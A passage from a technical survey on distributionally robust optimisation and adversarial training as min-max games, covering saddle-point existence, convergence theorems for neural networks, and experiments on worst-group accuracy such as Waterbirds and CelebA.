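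A penalty on the adversary can nevertheless change where training settles. If we subtract $\tfrac12(q-\tfrac12)^2$ from the adversary's objective in the $\tanh$ example, where $q$ is the weight on group 1, then by the same calculation as before, the robust model now attracts training once $\eta$ exceeds about 2.5. The adversary then responds to changes in the model fast enough that the model roughly descends the worst-case risk. The game still has no saddle point, so training can reach a robust model even when the saddle-point assumption is false.

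### Hidden convexity and very wide networks

A stronger conclusion needs a condition under which small gradients imply nearly optimal losses. One such condition, named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, requires a function $f$ to satisfy

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2\ge\mu\,\big(f(\theta)-\min f\big)$$

for some $\mu>0$ and every $\theta$. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, and a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ puts the loss within $\varepsilon^2/(2\mu)$ of the minimum. The function need not be convex.

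The condition can hold for a network because its loss is convex in the outputs. Let $H(\theta)$ list the network's outputs on the training examples, let $f(\theta)=F(H(\theta))$, and suppose $F$ has a curvature of at least $\alpha$ in every direction. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let $\sigma$ be the smallest factor by which $J^\top$ can stretch a vector. By the chain rule,

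$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\lVert J^\top\nabla F\rVert^2\ge\sigma^2\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2\ge2\alpha\sigma^2\,(F-\min F),$$

so the condition holds with $\mu=\alpha\sigma^2$ wherever $\sigma$ stays above a positive constant. For the two-layer network with score $ab$ on a single example, $\sigma^2=a^2+b^2$. At $a=b=0$ this is zero, and training can stall there with any loss.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* applies this idea to games in which each player chooses a network with one hidden layer. The objective has the form

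$$I_1(F_\theta)+I_2(F_\theta,G_\varphi)-I_3(G_\varphi),$$

where $F_\theta$ and $G_\varphi$ are the outputs of the two networks, $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex, and $I_2$ is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's outputs when the other's stay fixed. If the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds for both players, a pair at which both gradients vanish is a saddle point.

The players take turns. The minimising player takes a gradient step, and the maximising player then responds to the new parameters with a step of its own. The convergence proof has three parts:

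1. With random Gaussian starting weights of suitable size, $\sigma$ is large for both networks with high probability. It cannot fall below half its initial value within some distance $R$ of the starting point.
2. While the condition holds, the steps shrink geometrically. Their total length is therefore at most a constant times the square root of a measure of how far the starting pair is from equilibrium.
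3. If the networks are wide enough, this total is less than $R$. Training never leaves the region where the condition holds, and it converges to a saddle point exponentially fast.

For $n$ training examples with $d$ input features, the required width is of order $\mu^2n^3/d$, up to logarithms. Here $\mu$ now stands for the strong convexity of the objective in the outputs. If $\mu$ and all the constants were 1, a dataset with 1,000 examples and 100 features would need 10 million hidden units. For ordinary training, the paper cites a width of about $n^{3/2}$, which is about 32,000 units for the same dataset. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes rectified linear units, and input data that are well spread over all directions.

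The theorem also assumes that a saddle point exists, so it explains how training can find one but is not evidence that there is one. According to a footnote, bounded parameters would guarantee a saddle point by classical minimax theorems, but boundedness is not enough. The network with one hidden unit and three groups has a duality gap of 0.25 even with bounded weights and a loss that is convex in the outputs.

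The paper's DRO example, in which a second network generates the adversary's distribution, appears only in an appendix, and the main theorem does not cover it as it stands. The adversary's weight multiplies the loss, which is not linear in the model's predictions, so the coupling is not bilinear. The regularisation that the paper requires can add the missing curvature on the adversary's side, but it cannot make the coupling bilinear.

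A more general version of the argument might still work, because the weighted loss is convex in the predictions. Every group's weight would have to stay away from zero, since a group without weight contributes no curvature. The result would matter less for group DRO than it seems, because networks wide enough for this kind of proof can usually fit all their training labels, and an adversary who can only reweight the training examples then cannot meaningfully raise the loss.

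### A single neuron

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for group DRO itself, on one nonconvex model, that goes beyond stationarity. The model predicts $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is now a known activation function such as the rectified linear unit and $w$ is the vector to learn. The loss is the squared error, and the labels may contain arbitrary noise. The adversary chooses a mixture of $K$ groups and may be penalised for weighting them unequally.

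Let $w_*$ be the robust neuron and $\mathrm{OPT}$ its loss on its worst group. With high probability, the algorithm returns a vector $\hat w$ with

$$\lVert\hat w-w_*\rVert^2\le C\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the dimension or the number of groups. Cao and colleagues deduce that the loss of $\hat w$ on the worst-case mixture for $w_*$ is at most another constant times $\mathrm{OPT}$, plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. The same calculation works for each group separately, so the worst-case loss of $\hat w$ obeys a bound of this kind too.

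The result depends on how the inputs are distributed. In every group they must have light tails, and for every $w$ the examples on which the neuron is clearly active must vary in all directions. Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w\cdot x)-\sigma(w_*\cdot x))\,(w-w_*)\cdot x\big]\ge c_0\lVert w-w_*\rVert^2$$

in each group, for some $c_0>0$. The algorithm does not use the true gradient, which vanishes wherever a rectified linear unit is inactive. It replaces the slope of $\sigma$ by a constant, which gives a direction proportional to $(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y)\,x$. If the labels are exactly $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, the inequality shows that a step against this direction leads towards $w_*$ on average, in every group and therefore under every weighting. Noise in the labels makes the groups disagree, but only to an extent that $\mathrm{OPT}$ limits.

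Each iteration also extrapolates the group weights, so the model update depends on how the weights are changing as well as on their current values. The extrapolated weights can be negative, which complicates the proof. The guarantee applies to the last model, so no averaging is necessary. Without a penalty on the weights, the number of iterations is of order $\sqrt K/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the permitted length of $w$.

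This theorem bounds the distance to the robust neuron, but it does not show that this neuron minimises the loss under any fixed weights, as a saddle point would require. An efficient algorithm cannot avoid some constant factor above 1, because even with one group and Gaussian inputs, getting within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best loss takes more than polynomial time. But if the constants for the tails and for the slopes of $\sigma$ are all 1, the theorem's factor exceeds a trillion even for the most favourable values of the other constants. Cao and colleagues did not try to optimise it. With this factor, the bound is informative mainly when one neuron fits all the groups almost perfectly, and in that case every distribution is nearly a worst case and an approximate saddle point exists anyway.

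### How many steps for the adversary?

The theorems tend to favour a fast adversary. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, the maximising player's step size is at least 18 times the minimising player's. An experiment in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) suggests the opposite.

In Michel and colleagues' method, a second network, the adversary, gives each training example a score $s$ and a weight proportional to $e^s$. The weights add up to one within each small batch, and a Kullback-Leibler penalty keeps them from becoming too uneven. The model and the adversary normally take one gradient step each, at the same time. To test whether this schedule matters, Michel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on data from two domains, one of them severely under-represented, and let the adversary take extra steps between the classifier's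 updates. The adversary was either linear or a small network with two or four hidden units.

The classifier's accuracy on its worse domain, averaged over five runs, fell as the adversary took more steps, and fell further with the larger adversaries. Michel and colleagues also report that simultaneous updates made training much more stable. They do not claim that these updates reach the solution of the min-max problem, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees a global equilibrium in the nonconvex case.

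Their explanation is that a large adversary with enough time approaches the worst reweighting of individual examples, which favours high-loss examples, including mislabelled ones. A separate test on film reviews fits this account. When they replaced a tenth of the training labels with random ones, the accuracy of methods that compute the worst reweighting exactly fell by about 20 points, while that of their own method fell by about 5.

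The experiment measured accuracy on two domains, while the adversary could choose from a much larger set of distributions, so it does not show that a fast adversary takes training further from a saddle point. The extra steps may well have brought the adversary closer to a best response over the larger set, and a model that is robust over that set need not do well on the two domains. In that case, stopping the adversary early effectively restricts the uncertainty set. This may make the classifier more useful, but the adversary's weights at the end of such a run are not a worst-case distribution for the stated problem, let alone a least favourable one.

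## What changes when the adversary alters inputs instead of reweighting data?

A reweighting adversary can only change how much each existing example counts. An adversary who alters inputs can confront the model with examples that nobody has collected, such as a photograph with added noise too faint for people to notice. In the most common version, the adversary may move each input $x$ by a distance of at most $r$ but must leave the label $y$ alone, so the worst-case risk is

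$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le r}\ell(\theta;(x+u,y))\Big].$$

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) treat this pointwise attack as DRO over a Wasserstein ball in which no example may move further than $r$. They also study a looser ball that limits only the root mean square of the distances, so the adversary can move some images further than others to raise the loss most. For small $r$, the best attack moves each image in proportion to how steeply the loss rises there. Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 at half of the images and 1 at the other half. The adversary then moves each image in the steeper half by $1.34r$ and each of the others by $0.45r$. This raises the average loss by about $2.24r$, compared with $2r$ if every image moves by $r$.

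### Linear in the distribution, not in the perturbation

For a fixed model, the expected loss is still linear in the distribution $Q$. Both balls are also convex, because mixing two permitted distributions only mixes the moves that produce them. Such a mixture may move the same training example to two different places, each with probability one half. An adversary that must choose one altered version of each example cannot do this, and its payoff is then the loss as a function of the input, which is usually not concave.

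Letting the adversary alter inputs can be enough to eliminate a saddle point, even when the loss is convex in $\theta$. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ that predicts a number $z$, with loss $(\theta-z)^2$. The only training example is $z=0$, and the adversary may move it by at most 1. The worst-case risk is $(1+|\theta|)^2$, so the robust prediction is $\theta=0$, with a loss of 1. If the adversary commits to a single $z$ first, the best prediction is $\theta=z$, with zero loss, so the duality gap is 1. If the adversary instead commits to choosing $z=1$ or $z=-1$ with equal probability, the expected loss is $\theta^2+1$. The best prediction is again $\theta=0$, with an expected loss of 1, so the gap disappears and this distribution is the least favourable one.

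Nonconcavity also makes the worst perturbation hard to find. For $\theta=0.2$, gradient ascent on the loss from $z=0.5$ ends at $z=1$ with a loss of 0.64, although the loss at $z=-1$ is 1.44. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with rectified linear units. The loss under any practical attack may therefore be lower than the worst-case risk.

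### A price high enough to make the attack concave

Sinha and colleagues avoid the hard inner problem by charging the adversary for every move instead of giving it a budget. With a fixed price $\lambda$, the duality for the inner maximum turns the penalised worst-case risk into an average over training examples:

$$F(\theta)=\max_Q\{L(\theta,Q)-\lambda W_c(Q,\hat P)\}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,\hat z)\}\Big],$$

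where $W_c$ is the lowest total cost of transporting $\hat P$ to $Q$. Take the cost $c(z,\hat z)=\tfrac12\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$, and suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$. The curvature of the expression in braces is then at most $\kappa-\lambda$ in every direction. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\kappa$, the expression is strongly concave, so each example has exactly one worst altered version and gradient ascent finds it quickly.

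In the guessing example, $\kappa=2$. With a penalty parameter of 4, the adversary maximises $(\theta-z)^2-2z^2$ and moves the example to $z=-\theta$, which gives a penalised risk of $2\theta^2$. The guess $\theta=0$ and the example $z=0$ now form a saddle point. The adversary no longer needs to randomise, but at this saddle point it also leaves the example unaltered.

At each step, the training algorithm picks a training example, runs gradient ascent from there to find the altered version, and takes an ordinary gradient step for the model on that version. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the game is convex-concave, and the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. For a nonconvex loss, Sinha and colleagues prove only that the average squared length of the gradient of $F$ falls at this rate, down to a floor set by the accuracy of the inner maximisation. They assume that the gradients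 of the loss change smoothly with both the parameters and the data, which excludes rectified linear units but allows smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units.

As in DRO with a divergence penalty, a stationary point of $F$ is also a stationary point of ordinary training on the altered data. The learner's half of the saddle-point condition requires more than stationarity, and it can fail however easy the adversary's problem is. The function that Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan used to illustrate local minimax points is an example. Let the loss be $-\theta^2+5\theta z$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, let the only training example be $z=0$, and let the penalty weight be 2. The loss is linear in $z$, so the adversary's problem is strongly concave for any positive penalty weight. The penalised objective is $-\theta^2+5\theta z-z^2$. As before, the robust choice $\theta=0$ is the worst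 one if the adversary's reply $z=0$ stays fixed. The min-max value is 0 and the max-min value is $-1$.

Raising the price further does shrink the gap. Let $\theta_0$ be a model that ordinary training would give on $\hat P$. The min-max value is at most $F(\theta_0)$, and the adversary can secure $L(\theta_0,\hat P)$ by changing nothing. Strong concavity limits how much the adversary gains by moving, so

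$$\Delta\le F(\theta_0)-L(\theta_0,\hat P)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\lVert\nabla_z\ell(\theta_0;\hat z)\rVert^2}{2(\lambda-\kappa)}.$$

In the example, this bound is $12.5/\lambda$, which equals the actual gap when $\lambda$ is at least 12.5. At $\lambda=125$ the gap is only 0.1, but the robust models are $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$, the same models that ordinary training finds. A large $\lambda$ produces an approximate saddle point because it leaves the adversary almost no power to alter the inputs.

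Sinha and colleagues present their method as a defence against small to moderate perturbations, and its training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Bai and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty corresponds to some budget, but may be far from the right penalty for the budget one wants to withstand.

### Would the right training set be enough?

Słowik and Bottou's Theorem 2 is the counterpart of their stationarity result for group DRO when there are infinitely many distributions. For altered inputs, each rule that moves every example by at most $r$ produces one distribution, and the family $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all of these. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{Q}$ is tight, meaning that for any small share of probability, one bounded region contains all but that share under every distribution in the family. Images satisfy this because their pixel values are bounded. The theorem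 also assumes that the gradient of the expected loss is the average of a function of the example and the parameters. This function must be bounded and continuous, and it must change at a limited rate with the parameters.

Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the worst-case risk. Then there is a distribution $Q$ with

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,Q)=0,$$

and $Q$ is a mixture of distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$ or a limit of such mixtures. Without tightness, one can still construct mixtures whose gradients at $\theta^*$ tend to zero, but there may be no distribution at which the gradient is exactly zero.

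Słowik and Bottou ask whether this means that the right training images would solve the problem of adversarial examples. They answer that the right training distribution depends on which changes the designer considers invisible. If the permitted changes are too small, other changes that people cannot see may still fool the model. If they are too large, the set may include patterns that would also confuse people, and these can dominate training. Calibration constants could correct for that, but the method they recommend for groups, which first trains a separate model for each group, is impossible with infinitely many perturbations.

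As with finitely many groups, the stationary point need not be a minimum. In the example with loss $-\theta^2+5\theta z$ and a fixed limit on the moves, training on the unaltered example moves $\theta$ away from its robust value of 0. The theorem also does not require $Q$ to be a worst-case distribution. In the guessing example, the gradient at $\theta=0$ is zero both on the unaltered example, where the loss is 0, and under the coin toss, where the loss is 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether networks trained on a fixed set of altered images become robust.

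### When deterministic classifiers have an equilibrium

Results on classification under attack seem to conflict. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their game has no Nash equilibrium when the classifier and the adversary are both deterministic, and that some randomised classifier outperforms any deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, their randomised defence achieved an accuracy of 0.55 under an attack adapted to it, compared with 0.42 for standard adversarial training. Other work, however, finds an optimal deterministic classifier and a matching least favourable attack.

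The difference depends partly on whether the adversary is penalised. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), the advantage of randomised classifiers in the earlier work holds against regularised adversaries, whose objective includes a penalty. A small game shows how such a penalty matters. A positive example at $-1$ and a negative example at 1 each have probability one half. The adversary may move each by at most 1, so both can reach 0. A sensible classifier labels every other reachable point correctly and only has to choose a label for 0.

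If the adversary can move inputs without penalty, it moves both examples to 0, and every classifier has an error rate of one half. A classifier that labels 0 as positive has no higher error under any other attack, so the classifier and this attack form a saddle point. The table covers the case with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of probability moved, and gives the error rate minus the penalty.

| Examples that the adversary moves to 0 | Label at 0: positive | Label at 0: negative | Label at 0: coin toss |
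|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the positive one | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Only the negative one | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the classifier labels 0 as positive, moving the positive example incurs a penalty without causing an error, so the adversary moves only the negative one. The classifier would then do better to label 0 as negative, and the adversary would switch to moving only the positive example, so no deterministic pair is stable. If the classifier instead labels 0 at random with equal probability, the adversary gains from moving either example, and the worst case falls from 0.4 to 0.3. This classifier and the attack that moves both examples form a saddle point.

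Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium always exists when both players can randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* shows that the randomised game always has zero duality gap, so approximate equilibria always exist. The expected loss in this game is linear in each player's mixed strategy, as with mixtures of models in group DRO. An exact equilibrium may not exist because there may be no optimal mixture of classifiers.

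Randomising can help even when the adversary can move inputs without penalty, if the learner has few classifiers to choose from. Suppose the adversary can move a point up or down, and the learner has one classifier that errs only on points moved up and another that errs only on points moved down. Each classifier has a worst-case error of 1, but choosing between them with equal probability lowers it to one half. A learner who could use any function would follow each classifier where it is correct and make no errors.

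The existence results for deterministic classifiers let the learner assign any score to any input, subject only to measurability. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) prove such results for two classes and an adversary who may move every input by up to a fixed distance without penalty. The loss is a surrogate for the error rate, such as the exponential loss $e^{-s}$ for a positive example with score $s$. Suppose the adversary commits to an attacked distribution for each class, and let $\eta(x)$ be the resulting share of positives at input $x$. The learner can then choose the best score for $\eta(x)$ at every input separately, which no network with shared weights can do in general.

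Frank and Niles-Weed prove that some function minimises the worst-case surrogate loss and that a least favourable pair of attacked distributions exists. Any pair that is least favourable for the exponential loss is also least favourable for every other surrogate loss they consider, even though the optimal scores change with the loss.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* carries the theorem over to the error rate itself. The argument in this 2023 paper uses a surrogate loss that is never below the error and has the same lowest attainable value on any fixed pair of distributions. Let $f^*$ and the attacked pair $Q^*$ form a saddle point for the surrogate. Write $R$ and $R_s$ for the worst-case error and surrogate loss, and $v$ and $v_s$ for the lowest error and surrogate loss that any function can reach on $Q^*$. Then

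$$v\le R(f^*)\le R_s(f^*)=v_s=v.$$

All the terms are equal, so $f^*$ minimises the worst-case error and $Q^*$ is least favourable for it. The scores of $f^*$ may be infinite, but capping them at 1 and $-1$ doesn't change any label. A deterministic classifier is therefore optimal when the adversary's moves carry no penalty and the classifier can be any function. An actual network class may not contain the optimal function, in which case a mixture of networks can still have a lower worst-case error than any single network.

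### Learning the attack as a map

The adversary in these games chooses a distribution, which is awkward to compute with. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, replace it with a function $T$ that sends each input $x$ to an altered input $T(x)$, and solve

$$\min_\theta\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta;T(x))-\frac\lambda2\lVert T(x)-x\rVert^2\Big].$$

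Restricting the adversary to maps that send each point to a single place does not weaken it if $P$ has a density. A map cannot split a single training point between two places, but it can send half the mass of a continuous distribution to each. Brenier's theorem guarantees a map from $P$ to every distribution $Q$ with finite variance.

Their algorithm takes one gradient step for the model and one for the altered inputs in each iteration, instead of solving the adversary's problem completely every time. All their convergence theorems assume a smooth loss, and each finds a nearly stationary pair in a number of iterations of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gradient length. The remaining conditions depend on which player moves faster:

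- If the adversary is faster, its problem must have a unique solution for every model and almost every input, and must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. A high price $\lambda$ guarantees this through strong concavity. At a low price, where the adversary can move inputs far, it is an assumption.
- If the model is faster, the expected loss must be strongly convex in $\theta$ under every map that the run visits. Individual examples may have negative curvature as long as the average does not. For a network with a hidden layer this is very restrictive, since under a convex loss a wide network can do no better than one with a single hidden unit.
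- A variant with a more elaborate step for the adversary allows the loss to be nonconvex in $\theta$. In return, the adversary's reaction to a change in the model must be strong enough to outweigh the negative curvature, again at every map that the run visits.

If $\theta$ may take any value, the example with loss $-\theta^2+5\theta z$ and a penalty coefficient of 2 meets the conditions for a fast adversary. The algorithm approaches $\theta=0$ with the example unaltered. This gives the robust model, but it is not a saddle point. Cheng and colleagues use "least favorable" and "worst-case" for the same distribution, but their theorems do not show that the learned distribution is least favourable in the max-min sense. They acknowledge that the min-max and max-min problems may differ and share only their stationary points.

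In the image experiments, the adversary moved compressed codes of the images instead of the pixels. The experiments used 1,000 handwritten digits with 32-number codes and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 256-number codes. A second network learned to imitate the moves and could then apply them to new images, where it gradually deformed digits towards other classes. Both players' gradients shrank steadily during training, which is evidence of a stationary pair. Testing the learner's half of the saddle-point condition would also require showing that no retrained classifier has a much lower loss on the generated distribution.

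### A network as a mixture of neurons

Wang and Chizat (2023), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium of Continuous Games*, study a game in which a neural network does reach a saddle point. Their network has one hidden layer and computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j b_j\,s_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where the weights $b_j$ are non-negative and add up to one, each sign $s_j$ is $1$ or $-1$, and each vector $w_j$ has length 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, the learner maximises the expected margin $y f(x)$, which is positive when the classification is correct. This objective is linear in the weights $b_j$. A single neuron therefore plays the part of a model, and a network is a mixture of neurons. Unlike a random choice among networks, this mixture is a single deterministic predictor. If neurons and altered inputs range over compact sets and $\sigma$ is continuous, a saddle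 point exists by a classical minimax theorem.

The algorithm represents each player by a finite number of particles, which are neurons for the learner and altered inputs for the adversary. Each particle has a weight and a position. In every iteration, the weights grow or shrink exponentially according to how well the particles perform, and the positions follow the gradient. The practical version first takes a trial step for both players, then uses the gradients at the trial point for the real step. Without the trial step, the method fails to converge in some games.

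Wang and Chizat prove that the saddle point gap of a closely related method shrinks exponentially under the following assumptions:

- Both players choose from compact spaces without edges, and the second derivatives of the payoff change at a limited rate.
- The equilibrium is unique and consists of finitely many particles.
- At equilibrium, every other choice is strictly worse, and the payoff curves strictly around each particle.
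- The starting point is already close enough to the equilibrium. A warm-up phase with many particles in fixed positions can provide such a start.

These assumptions yield a global equilibrium of the mixed game, which is a much stronger result than a stationary point. However, one generally cannot check the uniqueness and curvature conditions before solving the game.

The experiments used five labelled points in the plane, 100 neurons and ten altered copies of each point. The activation was $\max(0,s)^3$, and the points could move by up to 0.2 or 0.3. In both cases the gap fell exponentially towards zero, and the final network correctly classified the whole disc around each point. The adversary's copies gathered where the discs came closest to the decision boundary. In a related experiment with rectified linear units and no altered inputs, the gap oscillated around 0.001.

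The adversary in these runs was stronger than a pointwise attacker because it could reweight the five points as well as move them, and it gave one of them almost no weight. Wang and Chizat equate the Wasserstein ball with all distributions on the union of the discs, although the ball would also fix the probability of each disc at one fifth. They leave the extension to logistic loss for future work. A saddle point would still exist with logistic loss, because the loss is convex in the network's output and the output is linear in the mixture of neurons, but their convergence proof relies on a payoff that is linear for both players.

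## What do experiments with trained networks show?

Suppose group DRO has produced a network $\hat\theta$ and a final set of adversary weights $\hat q$. If they form a saddle point, no other network of the same architecture has a lower loss under $\hat q$. Training new networks on those weights would test this directly:

1. Compute the loss of $\hat\theta$ on each group over the whole training set, without random elements such as dropout. Let $M$ be the largest group loss and $A$ the average of the group losses under $\hat q$.
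2. Keep the weights fixed at $\hat q$ and train new networks from scratch. Use several random starts, and let one extra run continue from $\hat\theta$. Let $B$ be the lowest weighted loss of any network, including $\hat\theta$ itself.
3. Compare the three numbers. The adversary can gain $M-A$ by changing its weights, and the model-builder can gain at least $A-B$ by changing the network.

If DRO used a penalty on the parameters, the retraining and all three numbers must include it.

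The model-builder's gain may be larger than $A-B$, because the best network may have a lower loss than any found by training. Suppose $\hat\theta$ has losses of 0.30 and 0.20 on two groups with weights 0.8 and 0.2, so $M=0.30$ and $A=0.28$. If retraining reaches $B=0.25$, the measured saddle point gap is $M-B=0.05$, and the pair cannot be an $\varepsilon$-saddle point for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.03. If the best network has a weighted loss of 0.22, the true gap is 0.08. Finding a good enough network by retraining can therefore refute the claim that a pair is close to a saddle point, but failing to find one does not confirm it.

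Refuting the claim for one pair does not prove that the game has a duality gap, because DRO training may have stopped short of a robust network, or $\hat q$ may be far from least favourable. The worst expected group loss of any random mixture of trained networks gives an upper bound on the max-min value. Proving a gap also requires a lower bound on the min-max value, which is harder to get because it must hold for every network. If a mixture reaches 0.20 and many attempts to train a single robust network stop at 0.30, a gap of about 0.1 is plausible but unproven.

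The retrained network's worst-group loss shows whether fixed weights can replace DRO, which is a more practical question. Fixed weights can fail even at an exact saddle point, because retraining may find a different minimiser.

The choice of $\hat q$ also needs care, since the weights may still be moving at the end of a run and a robust network can have many worst-case distributions. A Kullback-Leibler penalty on the adversary removes this ambiguity. If $\ell_i$ is the loss of $\hat\theta$ on example $i$, and the adversary maximises

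$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i},$$

its only best reply is $q_i\propto\hat p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. If $\hat\theta$ belongs to a saddle point, its partner must be this distribution. Anyone with a saved network could compute these weights in one pass through the data and then retrain on them.

Nobody appears to have published the complete test for a neural network. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, carried out something close to its first half. They regularly saved the model and the adversary during training, then scored each saved model by its highest validation loss under any saved adversary. This estimates how much the adversary could gain, but it gives little information about how much the model-builder could gain, because every saved model was trained against a changing adversary rather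 than a fixed one.

Their results also depend heavily on which saved model is tested. In a set of film reviews, they put the word "so" in front of 95 per cent of the negative reviews and 5 per cent of the positive ones. Selecting the model with the best average validation accuracy gave 0 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Selecting it using the saved adversaries gave 32 per cent, and selecting it with knowledge of the groups gave 51 per cent.

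### Networks that fit every training example

Large networks can often interpolate, meaning they reach a loss near zero on every training example. If $\hat\theta$ has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on every example and losses cannot be negative, then $\hat\theta$ forms an $\varepsilon$-saddle point with every distribution on the training examples, because the adversary cannot raise the loss above $\varepsilon$ and the model-builder cannot lower it below zero. These saddle points are exact when $\varepsilon = 0$. A low average loss is not enough, because the loss on a rare group may be much higher.

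Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that interpolating the training data guarantees little about performance on new data. They trained image networks on the waterbird dataset and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise hair colour, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. They also trained a language model on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its six groups combine these three labels with whether a negation word is present. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

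| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
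| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both CelebA networks fit the training data almost perfectly, but both classify only 41.1 per cent of the worst group correctly at test time. Each is close to a saddle point of the game on the training data. The adversary in that game can only reweight training photographs, so being close to a saddle point does not limit the loss on new photographs of blond men. It does not determine test performance on Waterbirds either, where both networks fit every training image but their worst-group test accuracies differ by 17 points.

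A penalty 1,000 times stronger than the default on CelebA, and 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds, prevents the networks from fitting all the training data. ERM then fits the rare group poorly, while DRO keeps that group's training accuracy high, and DRO's worst-group test accuracy on CelebA rises to 86.7 per cent. A direct test of whether some fixed weighting would have produced the same network has to use networks that do not interpolate, because the question is meaningful only for them.

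Even there, the network that performs best on new data need not solve the DRO problem on the training data. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. In the notation of calibrated DRO, this sets $r_g=-C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA. The adjustment changes the game and generally its least favourable weights, so even a confirmed saddle point of the unadjusted game would not be the target.

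### When the weights stop mattering

Interpolation also undermines importance weighting. According to Sagawa and colleagues, Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that the weights have little effect on neural networks trained without regularisation.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) offers a theory of this. It treats importance weighting and DRO as cases of one procedure, in which every example has a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ that may change from step to step. A linear model with squared error shows the mechanism. Up to a constant factor, gradient descent makes the update

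$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Every step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the model always has the form $\theta^{(0)}+\sum_i a_ix_i$. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one model of this form fits all $n$ labels, and it is the same whatever weights the examples are given.

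A linear model trained from zero on the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with labels 1 and 0, ends at $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ whether the example weights are equal or 0.99 and 0.01. The weights affect only how quickly the model fits each example. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result and requires the weights to stabilise after enough training. The argument may not apply to an example whose weight falls to zero, because that example then no longer influences training.

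In this setting, the direct test of retraining on $\hat q$ succeeds for any positive weights, because it gives the same zero-loss model as ordinary training. The test therefore cannot show whether $\hat q$ was a good choice. Real networks follow the linear theory only approximately, as the 17-point difference between ERM and DRO on Waterbirds shows.

Deleting an example, unlike lowering its weight, removes an equation that the interpolating model must satisfy, so the model can change. Balancing a dataset by discarding part of the larger groups can therefore work even when weighting the groups equally has no effect.

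### Equal weights against group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with training that samples every group equally often. They tried several penalties and stopping times, tuned the group adjustment for DRO, and chose networks by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation due to the limited number of test examples.

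| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
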